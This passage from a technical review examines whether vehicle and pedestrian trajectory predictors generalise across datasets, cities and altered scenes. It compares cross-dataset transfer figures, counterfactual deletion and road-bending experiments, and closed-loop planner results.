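In the same experiments, AutoBot predicted more accurately after training on a small local dataset than on a much larger one from elsewhere. On Argoverse 2 test scenes, it scored 2.90 after training on 30,000 Argoverse 2 samples and 3.23 after training on 1.8 million Waymo samples (lower is better). On nuScenes, it scored 3.38 with about 30,000 local samples and 3.73 with the full Waymo set. For a company entering a new city, a modest number of local recordings could be more useful than a much larger collection from cities where it already operates.

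Training on all three datasets together generally improved accuracy. AutoBot's average error fell steadily as Feng and colleagues increased the share of the combined data used for training from 20% to 100%. The benefit also depended on network size. MTR, with 60 million parameters, improved on both smaller datasets, while AutoBot, with 1.5 million, did not improve on Argoverse 2. None of the networks improved noticeably on the Waymo scenes, because the other two datasets add only 12% to the Waymo data.

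The combined training set includes recordings from every dataset in the test, so these gains don't show that a network trained on more data copes better with an unfamiliar place. The changes in MTR's error on nuScenes, listed below, show which movements it predicts better when it has more examples.

| Test cases | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2.15 | 2.23 |
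| Straight | 2.58 | 2.31 |
| Left turn | 4.85 | 2.82 |
| Left U-turn | 5.17 | 2.10 |
| Right U-turn | 8.13 | 2.98 |
| Extrapolation wrong by 30 to 50 m | 4.52 | 2.97 |
| Extrapolation wrong by 50 to 100 m | 4.25 | 4.20 |

U-turns are rare in all the datasets, but two million tracks contain enough of them to make a large difference. This supports Deo and Trivedi's view that learned models need large datasets. The last row covers the cases where the vehicle ended up farthest from where its past motion pointed. Over sixty times as much data hardly reduced the error in these cases. The test may contain few of them, so the figure is uncertain, but it fits the concern that adding ordinary traffic data helps least in predicting rare and abrupt behavior.

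### Making Argoverse 2 and Waymo comparable

Yao examined transfer between Argoverse 2 and Waymo in more detail. Yao lengthened the Waymo history from 1.1 to 5 seconds to match Argoverse 2, which left 4.1 seconds of each Waymo recording to forecast, and compared all networks over those 4.1 seconds. Yao kept only lane center lines and crosswalks from the maps because the two datasets describe lane boundaries differently. Each scene has one agent to predict, which had to be visible throughout. This left 199,908 training scenes from Argoverse 2 and 472,235 from Waymo.

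Removing the map details barely affected accuracy, but lengthening the history made the Waymo task easier. Waymo's engineers had favored agents that stop moving in a straight line or at a constant speed after the first 1.1 seconds, so with 5 seconds of history, a turn may be partly or completely over before the forecast begins.

Yao tested two published neural networks, QCNet and Forecast-MAE, and two new ones, EP-Q and EP-F. The new networks represent tracks, lanes and forecasts as polynomials, while the published ones use sequences of points. EP-Q follows QCNet's training method, which describes the scene from every agent's point of view and gives all agents equal weight. EP-F follows Forecast-MAE's, which concentrates on one selected agent and forecasts the others as a side task.

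The table shows the average error in metres when each network offers a single path.

| Network | Waymo scenes, trained on Waymo | Waymo scenes, trained on Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 scenes, trained on Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 scenes, trained on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.90 | 1.66 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.89 | 1.74 | 0.99 | 1.61 |
| EP-F | 0.83 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 1.52 |
| EP-Q | 0.82 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.46 |

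Of the four networks trained on Argoverse 2, EP-Q was the least accurate on that dataset but the most accurate on Waymo scenes. Forecast-MAE was almost as accurate as QCNet on Argoverse 2 but much less accurate on Waymo scenes.

The result is less clear when each network predicts six paths and only the one closest to the true path is scored. On Waymo scenes, QCNet's average error was then slightly lower than EP-Q's, at 0.52 m against 0.53 m. But QCNet's error was 29% higher than on the dataset it was trained on, while EP-Q's was only 8% higher. Forecast-MAE's error rose by 0.295 m, or 69.7%. A version of Forecast-MAE trained only on the selected agents did little better, with a rise of 0.279 m, or 61.5%. Forecast-MAE also transferred poorly in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026), where MTR and another general-purpose network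 did better.

### Did the larger dataset transfer better?

Yao expected networks trained on the larger Waymo set to generalize better, but most generalized worse. EP-Q's single-path error fell by 0.02 m when the network went from training on Argoverse 2 to testing on Waymo, and rose by 0.64 m, or 78%, in the other direction. Yao suggests that the cause may be Argoverse 2's noisier tracks, Waymo's easier forecasting task or settings tuned for Argoverse 2, but did not test these explanations.

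This calculation compares a network's errors on two different sets of scenes. If the Waymo scenes are easier, a network trained on Argoverse 2 can have a lower error on them than on Argoverse 2 scenes, even if training on Waymo data would have made it much more accurate. A fairer test compares the same network's errors on Waymo scenes after training on each dataset. EP-Q's error on these scenes was 1.14 m after training on Argoverse 2 and 0.82 m after training on Waymo data. Training on Argoverse 2 therefore made its error 39% higher, although the first calculation showed no increase.

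By this measure, training on Waymo data transferred better for three of the four networks. On Argoverse 2 scenes, it raised error by 26% for EP-Q, 41% for EP-F and 63% for Forecast-MAE. Training on Argoverse 2 and testing on Waymo raised error by 39%, 59% and 96%. Only QCNet did worse after training on Waymo data, with an increase of 84%, against 60% in the other direction. Yao had to limit the number of agents and map elements in QCNet's Waymo training because the full scenes did not fit in memory, which may have contributed to this result. Measured this way, Yao's figures largely agree with those of Feng and colleagues, who also compared networks on the same test scenes. EP-Q still has the smallest increase in both directions.

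### Why polynomials may help

A 5-second history in these datasets has 50 positions, or 100 coordinates. A degree-five polynomial describes the same movement with 12 numbers, six for each direction. It can capture the overall path but not most of the small measurement errors.

Those errors differ between datasets. For a vehicle 10 m away, Yao estimated a distance error of about 5.5 cm in Argoverse 2 and 1.9 cm in Waymo. QCNet and Forecast-MAE use the differences between successive positions. If the errors are independent, the error in each difference is about √2 times as large, or 7.8 cm and 2.7 cm. Since the positions are a tenth of a second apart, a car driving directly away at a steady 10 m/s would seem to speed up and slow down by about 0.8 m/s in Argoverse 2 and 0.3 m/s in Waymo. A network trained on Waymo data could treat the larger fluctuations in Argoverse 2 as real changes in speed.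 Fitting a polynomial first removes most of these fluctuations from the network's input.

The maps differ too. Argoverse 2 describes a straight piece of lane by its two end points, while Waymo adds points all along it. The same road therefore produces different inputs for a network that reads the points directly, but a polynomial fitted to either set of points gives the same line. In both cases the polynomial is a hand-crafted restriction that prevents the network from learning peculiarities of the recordings.

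The comparison does not isolate the effect of the polynomials, because the models also differ in size. EP-Q and EP-F have about 0.3 million parameters, while Forecast-MAE has 1.9 million and QCNet 7.6 million, and a smaller network may be less able to memorize details of its training data. The training method also matters. QCNet's final single-path error rose by 1.80 m on moving to Waymo when it was trained on only the selected agent, but by 1.07 m when it was trained on all agents. Training on all agents did not help when QCNet was trained on Waymo and tested on the other dataset.

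*SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) reports a larger reversal on freeways, in tests of models that predict the speeds of cars following each other in a line. The LSTM with the lowest error on highD had average speed errors of 3.3 and 3.7 m/s when it ran without adjustment on the two NGSIM freeways. A network with built-in physical constraints had errors of about 1.3 m/s. A speed error of 3.3 m/s that lasts 5 seconds puts a car's predicted position more than 16 m from its true position.

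### Explicit rules in new places

A direct test of Deo and Trivedi's claim would fit a hand-crafted interaction model and a network to data from the same freeway, then run both unchanged on another. *CAMNet* tests a network for cars in a new place, but the only explicit model in its comparison is constant velocity. On Argoverse 2, the dataset used to train the networks, an LSTM without information about neighbors had an average error of 5.22 m at 6 seconds, compared with 6.03 m for constant velocity. The study then evaluates its own network on data from Modena, Italy, and describes the results as promising.

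The Modena data come from radio messages in which cars report their own position and speed. About 98% of the scenes contain only one vehicle, and none contains more than three, so the test hardly measures how well models predict interaction. Other traffic was probably present but not recorded, because few cars send such messages. A car driving straight at a steady 10 m/s sends a message only about every 0.4 seconds, when it has moved 4 m. Three out of four positions in the finished tracks are then interpolated, which may make the motion look steadier, and so easier to predict, than it was.

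*TrajEvo* compares pedestrian predictions from neural networks with those from explicit rules that account for interaction. Both the rules and the networks were developed using ETH-UCY data, so only the Stanford recordings were new to them. Each method could predict 20 paths, and only the one closest to the pedestrian's actual path counted.

| Method | Average error on ETH-UCY (m) | Average error on the Stanford data (pixels) |
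|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.52 | 18.82 |
| EigenTrajectory, a neural network | 0.21 | 14.55 |
| TrajEvo rules | 0.35 | 12.59 |

The neural network was clearly more accurate on familiar recordings, but on unfamiliar ones the rule-based model's error was 13% lower overall and 7% lower for the final position. The constant-velocity model is at a disadvantage here because it predicts only one path. Adding random variation lowered its error on ETH-UCY from 0.52 m to 0.47 m.

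The rules worked in the new place mainly because they vary a simple extrapolation well, and modeling interaction contributed little. In the program printed for one of the ETH-UCY scenes, 14 of the 20 paths continue the person's recent average velocity with random variations, three rotate the latest velocity by a random angle, and one slows the person down. Only the other two take other pedestrians into account, by pushing people apart when they are within about a metre of each other. The push is so weak that one neighbor changes the forecast by less than 1 cm over 4.8 seconds. The Social Force model, which has a much stronger hand-written interaction, had an error of 1.06 m on ETH-UCY, twice that of constant velocity.

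Such a method suits pedestrians better than cars. In 4.8 seconds, a person walking at 1.3 m/s covers about 6 m, often across open ground where continuing straight ahead is a reasonable guess. A car in a city covers about 60 m in that time, and the road may bend or reach an intersection. Neither the TrajEvo rules nor the networks in that comparison used a map. Drivers also react to vehicles much farther away than a metre, and to lanes, signals and rights of way. A rule for cars would have to account for all of this, and engineers or an automated search could get any part of it wrong for a new city.

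## Experiments that alter the traffic scene

When a network loses accuracy in another city, the roads, the drivers and often the sensors have all changed, so researchers can't tell from the errors which change caused them. They can separate the causes by changing one thing in recorded traffic and holding the rest fixed. For example, the predicted path should stay the same if they delete a parked car that no driver reacted to, and it should follow the new curve if they bend the road. Such experiments show which cues a model relies on, but not how often a misleading cue occurs in real traffic, because the researchers choose which scenes to alter and by how much.

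### Cars in unfamiliar grid cells

Deo and Trivedi used this method to test their argument that, in social pooling, a layer with separate weights for every grid cell learns nothing about cells that stayed empty in training. They removed every training example with a car in an odd-numbered cell of the predicted vehicle's own lane, and every test example with a car in an even-numbered cell of that lane. During the test, every car in that lane was therefore in an unfamiliar cell, but only one cell (4.6 m) from a familiar one.

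The error of the network with separate weights rose almost to that of an LSTM with no information about neighbors, even though the network's training data included many cars one car length away. Convolutional pooling, which uses the same filters at every position, lost less accuracy.

The filtering also left mostly training examples from lighter traffic, because if a lane contains three other cars, all three are in even-numbered cells only about one time in eight. This may explain some of the lost accuracy, but the comparison between the two networks is fair because both had the same training data. The comparison covers only a mild kind of unfamiliarity, a car shifted by one length on the same freeway.

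### Deleting road users who should not matter

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) altered scenes from the Waymo dataset. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every agent that influenced how the Waymo vehicle drove. An agent counted as causal if even one of the five marked it, because deleting an influential agent by mistake would spoil the test. Even so, only 13% of agents were causal on average. The researchers deleted the rest and had several networks predict the Waymo vehicle's path, scoring the best of six predictions.

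| Network | Average error, full scene (m) | Average error after deletion (m) | Average change per scene (m) | Change as a share of the original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |

The last two columns show the size of changes in error, regardless of whether the error rose or fell. If the error rises by 0.3 m in one scene and falls by 0.3 m in another, the average error stays the same although both forecasts changed. Such offsetting changes were common. MultiPath++ became more accurate in 43% of scenes after the deletion, and the average errors of the three networks rose by only 3% to 6%. The figure of 25% to 38% therefore measures how unstable the forecasts were, not how much worse they became.

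When researchers deleted uninvolved agents, the prediction error changed by 0.1 m or less in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, sometimes by as much as 8 m. In one scene, a network correctly predicted a right turn with those agents present but didn't predict the turn at all after they were deleted.

The networks distinguished relevant agents from irrelevant ones to some extent. Deleting the causal agents changed the error by 0.145 m on average, and deleting an equal number of non-causal agents changed it by 0.051 m. But non-causal agents are so numerous that deleting all of them had nearly as large an effect, 0.131 m.

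Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons. The networks may use other vehicles to infer where the road runs, even though they also receive a map. Some forecasts did break the map's rules after the deletion. The networks may also have learned accidental correlations, for example with the number of cars in a distant parking lot. Or they may have seen too few nearly empty scenes in training, in which case the experiment partly measures how they respond to unusually empty streets.

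Some of the changes in the predictions may be justified. The annotators had instructions to mark only the car directly ahead in a queue, although braking at the front eventually affects every car behind. Deleting the cars farther ahead removes an early warning that a good predictor should use.

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, repeated the deletions with two other networks, MTR and EDA. Deleting the non-causal agents changed their errors by 12.7% and 17.0%, and deleting the causal ones changed them by 61.7% and 72.7%. Causal agents had four to five times as much effect as non-causal ones, whereas in 2022 the two effects were almost equal. The lower percentages for non-causal agents overstate the improvement, because these networks had larger errors to begin with, about 0.66 m overall. The changes amount to roughly 8 to 11 cm, compared with 7 to 14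 cm for the networks in the table.

Navarro and colleagues made the test harder by also changing the training data. They set aside the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal agents, trained four networks on the rest, and tested them on those crowded scenes with the non-causal agents deleted. The minFDE, the endpoint error of the closest of six predicted paths, was 21% to 27% higher than on familiar scenes. But it also rose by 12% for a simple network that receives no map or information about neighbors. Deleting neighbors cannot affect that network, so the crowded scenes must have been harder even before the deletion, which explains only part of the increase.

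*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) extends the method to driving networks that work from camera images and write out their reasoning before they produce a path for the ego vehicle. It erases from the images the object that the reasoning gives as the cause of an action, runs the network again, and compares the new reasoning and path with the originals. If the reasoning attributes the braking to a pedestrian but the network brakes just as hard with the pedestrian erased, the reasoning did not describe what controlled the car.

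### How much the neighbors contribute

A network can also go wrong by failing to use information about the road users near the one whose path it predicts. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, to measure how much each input contributes to accuracy. An input's Shapley value is the reduction in error from adding it, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

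Suppose a predictor's error is 10 m with no information, 2 m with only the car's own past track, 9 m with only a neighbor's track, and 1.5 m with both. Adding the neighbor's track first reduces the error by 1 m, and adding it second reduces the error by 0.5 m, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.75 m. The Shapley value of the car's own track is 7.75 m, the average of 8 m and 7.5 m. The two values add up to the full reduction of 8.5 m.

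On nuScenes, the Trajectron++ network had an average error of 0.49 m both with and without neighbors. A version with a separate link to each neighbor had an error of 0.26 m either way. An agent inserted from an unrelated scene received about the same Shapley value as a real neighbor. Results on pedestrian recordings were similar.

Makansi and colleagues got a different result when they trained the same two networks on the movements of professional basketball players. Removing the other players and the ball raised the errors by 36% and 57%. The networks could therefore learn interaction when movement depended on it strongly enough. In most of the recorded driving, a car's own past track was apparently sufficient to predict its movement.

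A Shapley value near zero may mean that the neighbors had no influence on the driver, or that the network failed to learn the influence they had. An average over a whole dataset can't distinguish these cases, and a few important encounters hardly affect it. The result also doesn't hold for all traffic. On the NGSIM freeways, which include congested periods, social pooling reduced an LSTM's error by 27%.

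Jost and colleagues found that later networks do use neighboring agents in their predictions. On Waymo scenes with at most 24 agents, MTR's average error was 0.70 m with all the neighbors and 0.89 m with none. The benefit was smaller on nuScenes, where a network called QEANet had an error of 1.05 m with neighbors and 1.12 m without. With only the neighbors that improved its accuracy, QEANet's error would have been 0.96 m. They conclude that many of the other neighbors mislead the network.

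This last figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the selection uses the vehicle's true future path. Even if each neighbor's effect were random, picking the helpful ones afterwards would reduce the error. A comparison of five QEANet networks, trained on the same data with different random seeds, gives better evidence. The networks agreed on which neighbors were helpful only slightly more often than chance, so two versions of a predictor with the same test score could respond differently to the same cut-in. In MTR, too, the agents that people had marked as causal were only slightly more likely than others to improve the forecast.

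Jost and colleagues tried to fix this by limiting how much information about neighbors reaches the rest of the network. The effect of deleting non-causal agents fell from 12.7% to 11.6% for MTR and from 17.0% to 14.8% for EDA. The effect of deleting causal agents also fell, which is not clearly an improvement because a predictor should respond to them. The set of helpful neighbors still varied between separately trained networks.

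### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, left the traffic in place and reshaped the map. Their program moves each point of the road sideways by an amount that depends on its distance x ahead of the car, starting 5 m away. One of its three shapes, the ripple, uses

f(x) = a[1 − cos(2πk(x − 5))]

With a = 6 m and k = 0.017 per metre, the road curves 12 m to one side and back every 59 m. The other two shapes are a single turn and two turns in opposite directions.

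A car must be able to drive the new road, so the program limits its speed to √(μgR), where R is the radius of the tightest bend, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient, set at 0.7. The tightest bends of this ripple have a radius of about 15 m, which allows 10 m/s. If the recorded car approached faster, the program slows it down.

For each network and scene, the program tried 60 alterations and kept the one that put the most predicted points off the road. The recordings came from Argoverse, the predecessor of Argoverse 2, and the forecasts covered 3 seconds.

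| Predictor | Forecasts that leave the original road | Forecasts that leave the altered road |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| Hand-crafted lane follower | 0% | 0% |

Bahari and colleagues suggest that the three networks rely too much on past movement. In ordinary recordings, a car approaching a bend has often begun to turn or slow down, so the networks can usually predict its path without the map. On an altered road, a car that has been driving straight reaches a bend after 5 m, and only the map shows that the bend is coming.

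In map data from New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico, the researchers found real roads shaped like the altered ones where LaneGCN also predicted that the car would leave the road. But the 66% is the share of scenes for which the search found at least one shape that misled LaneGCN, not the share of unfamiliar roads on which it would fail. Further training on altered roads reduced the figure to 46% without making LaneGCN less accurate on the original roads.

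The lane follower steers a simulated car along the center of its lane within the limits of vehicle dynamics. Its perfect score confirms that a car could drive the altered roads, and it is a rare example of a hand-crafted model evaluated on the same test as the networks. But it stays on the road by design and has no interaction model. The test also doesn't check whether it predicted the right speed or turn.

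A learned model can use a similar constraint. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) applied the three shapes at 18 strengths each to 100 scenes from Argoverse 2. HPTR, a transformer network, predicted paths that left the road at some point in 66% of its forecasts, compared with 1.0% for a network that uses the road boundaries to guide its forecasts. Engineers can build in this constraint because the map contains the boundaries, but they can't prevent errors about interaction in the same way because no map shows where another driver will give way.

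Some researchers also search for small changes in other vehicles' movements that cause the largest possible errors. These adversarial tests can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in ordinary recordings. Navarro and colleagues caution that the altered movements may be implausible, in which case a failure might not matter on the road.

### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

Researchers can also leave scenes as recorded and change which ones the network sees in training. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) does this to test new arrangements of familiar traffic. It describes each predicted agent's situation in two parts. The ego context ("ego" here means the predicted agent, not the self-driving car) covers the agent's movement, its lane, its speed relative to the limit, and nearby stop signs, crosswalks and traffic lights. The social context covers the positions of other agents,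 how fast the gaps to them are closing, and how close in time the predicted agent and another agent would reach a point where their paths cross.

Using only the observed past, a program turned these features into 346 numbers for the ego context and 1,443 for the social context. A neural network compressed each list to 16 numbers. For each type of road user, a clustering algorithm then sorted the results into 11 ego contexts and 11 social contexts, giving 121 possible pairs.

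In the closed-world test, the training data contains both contexts but never together. For example, it might include cars above the speed limit and cars approaching a crossing vehicle, but no speeding car that approaches a crossing vehicle. In the open-world test, at least one of the two contexts is missing from the training data.

Stoler and colleagues withheld the contexts in which a simple extrapolation of past movement was least accurate, so both test sets were about 20% harder than the familiar data by that measure. To offset this, the researchers averaged the errors across difficulty levels so that easy cases would not dominate.

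The experiment used a small version of MTR trained on about 500,000 Waymo tracks. The gap is the average percentage increase in three measures: minADE, minFDE, and minFDE plus a penalty for giving the closest path a low probability. It was 5.0% in the closed world and 14.7% in the open world, so new pairs of familiar contexts reduced the network's accuracy much less than new contexts did. In the closed world, minADE rose only 0.2%, so the added error was mainly at the end of the forecast.

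Stoler and colleagues then made two changes to the network. They added three layers of 12 small modules each, and a component that weights the modules based on the two contexts. This lets an unfamiliar pair of contexts use modules trained on other pairs. They also trained the network to estimate how hard each scene would be to predict by simple extrapolation, because this might help it distinguish cautious from aggressive behavior.

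| Test and network | minFDE on familiar pairs (m) | minFDE on unfamiliar pairs (m) | Reported gap | Gap from the same network's familiar error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world, original | 4.63 | 4.99 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Closed world, changed | 4.41 | 4.84 | 2.8% | 7% |
| Open world, original | 4.33 | 5.15 | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Open world, changed | 4.28 | 5.01 | 11.5% | 13% |

The reported gaps fell to 2.8% and 11.5%, but they compare the changed network's error on unfamiliar pairs with the original network's error on familiar ones. The changed network was also more accurate on familiar pairs. When its own error on those pairs is the baseline, the closed-world gap grew from 5.0% to about 7%, and the open-world gap shrank only to about 13%. The changes made forecasts more accurate in both tests, lowering minFDE on unfamiliar pairs by about 3%, but did not make the network better at applying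 what it had learned to new pairs of known contexts.

Navarro and colleagues divided about 45,000 Waymo scenes in two further ways. When they withheld unusual road layouts, minFDE rose by 8% to 37% across four networks. When they withheld the 15% of scenes most relevant to the ego vehicle's safety, minFDE rose by 8% to 21%. The share of scenes in which a predicted path came within 0.25 m of another agent's actual path rose more, by 21% to 45%. With an ordinary random split, minFDE changed by about 1% or less.

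AutoBot lost the most accuracy on the safety-relevant scenes but had the fewest of these predicted near-collisions, in 3.2% of scenes, compared with 6.6% to 7.8% for the other networks. A small loss of accuracy in unfamiliar traffic therefore doesn't mean that a network's forecasts are safer to use.

### The same alterations applied to hand-crafted models

None of these experiments includes a hand-crafted interaction model. Learned models have a longer record of failures partly because researchers have tested them more, so the comparison is uneven. The earlier freeway system by Deo, Rangesh and Trivedi uses ten HMMs and an energy function, and its formulas suggest how it would respond to altered scenes. The discussion below is based on those formulas, not on experiments.

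The odd and even cells should make little difference to the energy function or the HMMs. The energy function's penalty is λ divided by the closest predicted distance between two vehicles, so it is 0.11λ at 9.1 m and 0.07λ one car length farther on, at 13.7 m, whether or not any recording contained a car there. The HMMs process one vehicle at a time and don't use the grid.

Deleting irrelevant vehicles would not affect the HMMs' classifications, but it could affect the energy function. A car about 50 m away has little effect, since a lane change that brings the predicted vehicle 3 m closer to it would raise the penalty by only 0.0013λ. A parked car beside the lane has a larger effect, even if no driver would react to it. If the predicted vehicle would pass 2.5 m from the parked car by keeping its lane and 6 m from it by changing lanes, the penalties are 0.40λ and 0.17λ. With λ = 2, the parked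 car makes a lane change about 1.6 times as likely relative to keeping the lane. Deleting the parked car could therefore change the prediction, as it can with a network, but with the energy function an engineer can calculate the effect in advance and exclude parked cars from the sum.

Deleting relevant vehicles should change the prediction. If the three cars blocking the right lane in one of the recorded freeway scenes were removed, the energy function would again allow an overtake on the right. The HMMs alone would make the same prediction with or without those cars, so they would pass the test with irrelevant vehicles but fail this one. Low sensitivity to deleting irrelevant vehicles is therefore a good sign only if the model also responds to relevant ones.

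In tests on recorded traffic, the energy function barely changed this system's average position error. Neighbors also had little effect on the average position error of the driving networks that Makansi and colleagues tested.

On a bent road, the outcome would depend on how the program measures position. On the ripple described above, a car that stays in its lane moves 3.5 m sideways, a full lane width, within about 11 m of the start of the bend. If the program measures sideways movement from a straight line, the HMMs will probably report a lane change. If it measures from the lane center, the input won't show the bend. Deo and Trivedi's network also uses positions along and across the freeway, so its result would depend on the same choice. We could therefore learn little from this test about how hand-crafted and learned interaction models differ.

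The freeway system should do well on the closed-world test. Its HMMs score each vehicle's maneuver separately, and the energy function then adds a distance penalty, so the system can score a familiar maneuver in an unfamiliar arrangement of cars without an example of the two together. But the penalty ignores how fast one vehicle approaches another, so the score may be poor. In the open-world test, an unfamiliar context could include a maneuver outside the ten classes, such as a U-turn, which the system cannot predict.

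## Simulations in which the car acts on its predictions

Tests on recorded scenes, altered or not, end with the forecast. On the road, the planner acts on the forecast, and the ego vehicle's movement then changes what other drivers do. Closed-loop simulation includes this feedback, so it comes closer to measuring safety than an accuracy test. But most closed-loop studies compare whole planners rather than predictors, and the drivers around the ego vehicle are computer models.

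### From a wrong forecast to the brakes

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s, and a car 20 m ahead in the next lane, travelling at 10 m/s, is about to cut in. The ego vehicle has to slow by 5 m/s before the gap closes. This requires a steady deceleration equal to the square of the speed difference divided by twice the gap, or 5² / (2 × 20) ≈ 0.6 m/s². Each second without braking shortens the gap by 5 m.

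| Braking begins | Gap left (m) | Deceleration to avoid contact (m/s²) | Deceleration to stay 4 m back (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| After 2 s | 10 | 1.25 | 2.1 |
| After 3 s | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

A predictor that recognizes the cut-in immediately gives the ego vehicle time to slow down gently. If the predictor takes three seconds, the ego vehicle can still avoid contact, but ordinary tires don't have enough grip to keep it 4 m behind the other car. An accuracy test would record a sideways error of one lane width both for the missed cut-in and for a missed lane change far behind the ego vehicle that affects nobody.

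The opposite error is to predict cut-ins that never happen. If the next lane is full of cars travelling at 10 m/s and the predictor forecasts that each will cut in, the ego vehicle also slows to 10 m/s and takes 100 seconds to cover a kilometre instead of 67. Drivers behind it have to brake for no visible reason. On a ramp, the same error can make the ego vehicle freeze, because the planner never finds a gap that is predicted to stay open.

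A well-calibrated probability helps with both errors. Braking at 0.6 m/s² for one second slows the car by only 0.6 m/s, so a planner can respond to a 20% chance of a cut-in and speed up again if the other car stays in its lane.

### Merging in the Leeds studies

Researchers at the University of Leeds checked whether Deo and Trivedi's convolutional pooling network reproduces the interactions that matter to a planner. Their tests are not closed-loop, since every vehicle except the predicted one moves as it did in the NGSIM recordings. Srinivasan, Hasan and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing merging behaviors observed in naturalistic data*, looked at 258 vehicles joining the two freeways from a ramp. For each one they computed its lead over a vehicle in the outermost freeway lane,

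T = d_h/v_h − d_m/v_m

where d is the distance to the merging point, v the speed, h the freeway vehicle and m the merging one. If the freeway car is 60 m away at 20 m/s and the merging car 30 m away at 15 m/s, the merging car leads by one second.

In the recordings, a vehicle that led by more than about one second on US 101, or two seconds on the slower I-80, nearly always went first. The network reproduced this pattern closely, up to five seconds before the merge. It did not reproduce courtesy lane changes, in which a freeway driver moves over to make room. Recorded drivers on US 101 made these changes more often when the two vehicles would otherwise have arrived at about the same time, but the network's predicted drivers did not.

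*Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) added two predictors with more hand-crafted structure. IPBT builds candidate paths from a map, weights them with a neural network and revises them if they would collide. BIP-KM infers each driver's goal using a map and equations of motion, and treats every vehicle as if it were alone. The convolutional pooling network had the lowest RMSE at five seconds, 4.49 m, compared with 5.62 m for IPBT and 6.21 m for BIP-KM.

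All three models matched the recorded pattern of who merges first almost perfectly. BIP-KM ignores other vehicles, so a predictor can evidently pass this test without an interaction model. None of the models reproduced the courtesy effect on US 101, and the network with the lowest RMSE predicted the fewest lane changes during merges on both freeways. Away from the ramps, some of the models predicted one freeway's lane-changing pattern on the other.

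Srinivasan and colleagues also counted how often a predicted vehicle came within 0.3 m of another. This happened in fewer than 1% of interactions, but generally more often than in the recordings. The convolutional pooling network did badly on congested I-80. BIP-KM was mostly as good as IPBT, although only IPBT checks for collisions.

The courtesy result could be due to chance, because the difference among human drivers was statistically significant (p = 0.037) on only one freeway and in only one of five time windows, and a single significant result is not surprising among that many comparisons. The tests also used only each model's most likely path. If a model gives a lane change a probability of 40% in each of ten cases, and four of the ten drivers change lanes, its probabilities are right, but the test counts no predicted lane changes. Still, the studies show that which interactions a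 model has learned cannot be inferred from a ranking by RMSE.

### One planner, several predictors

The cleanest way to measure how a predictor affects driving is to swap the predictor and keep the planner fixed. Tran, Wu and colleagues did this in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), using a simulator of crowded streets with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They trained the predictors on recordings from the same simulator, so the traffic was familiar, and ran 50 scenarios for each predictor and setting. They scored the driving by averaging safety (how rarely the ego vehicle came within 1 m of another road user), speed and smoothness.

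Tran and colleagues found no significant correlation between a predictor's average error on the recordings and the driving score, but the error measured while the car drove with the predictor was strongly correlated with the score. If a predictor makes the car hesitate, for example, other drivers go first, and the predictor then has to forecast a situation that isn't in the recordings. They attribute 77% of the mismatch between accuracy on the recordings and driving performance to this effect of the car's behavior on traffic when the car uses a simple planner, and 70% when it uses a more advanced one.

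Computation speed also mattered, because the advanced planner evaluates many possible futures and needs new predictions for each. In one setting it had to run in real time, and in another the simulator allowed thirty times as long.

| Predictor | Time per prediction (s) | Driving score in real time | Driving score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.761 |
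| Constant acceleration | 0.001 | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM | 0.014 | 0.649 | 0.733 |
| HiVT, a transformer | 0.024 | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN, a graph network | 0.024 | 0.637 | 0.742 |

The two crudest predictors led to the best driving in real time. With more time, the networks led to driving that was nearly as good, but social pooling still brought no benefit over a plain LSTM. The differences in the last column are small for a test of 50 scenarios, and because the score includes speed, the table does not show that predicting constant velocity is safer. It does suggest that small gains in accuracy are a poor guide to how well the car will drive. According to Abdel Madjid and colleagues, the top two entries on a Waymo forecasting leaderboard differed by 0.01 m in minADE.

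### A rule-based planner wins on nuPlan

Most closed-loop results come from nuPlan, a benchmark that starts each run from a recorded situation and lets the planner drive from there. It scores each run from 0 to 100 on progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance, and gives a zero if the planner causes a collision.

In 2023 a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed won the nuPlan competition. It simulates 15 ways of following its lane, combining five target speeds with three sideways positions up to 1 m from the center line. It then scores each one with a hand-written cost function and picks the best. On Val14, a standard set of 1,118 ordinary scenarios, it scored 92, while four learned planners of the time scored between 50 and 75.

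This was a success for a hand-crafted planner but not for a hand-crafted interaction model, because PDM-Closed assumes that every other vehicle keeps its current velocity (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, *Mosaic*, 2026). Constant velocity was the least accurate predictor in Deo and Trivedi's freeway comparison, but its errors over the first second were small, and a planner that keeps replanning can correct many mistakes before they matter. Following a lane at a safe distance apparently requires little knowledge of how drivers influence each other.

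### Rare scenarios

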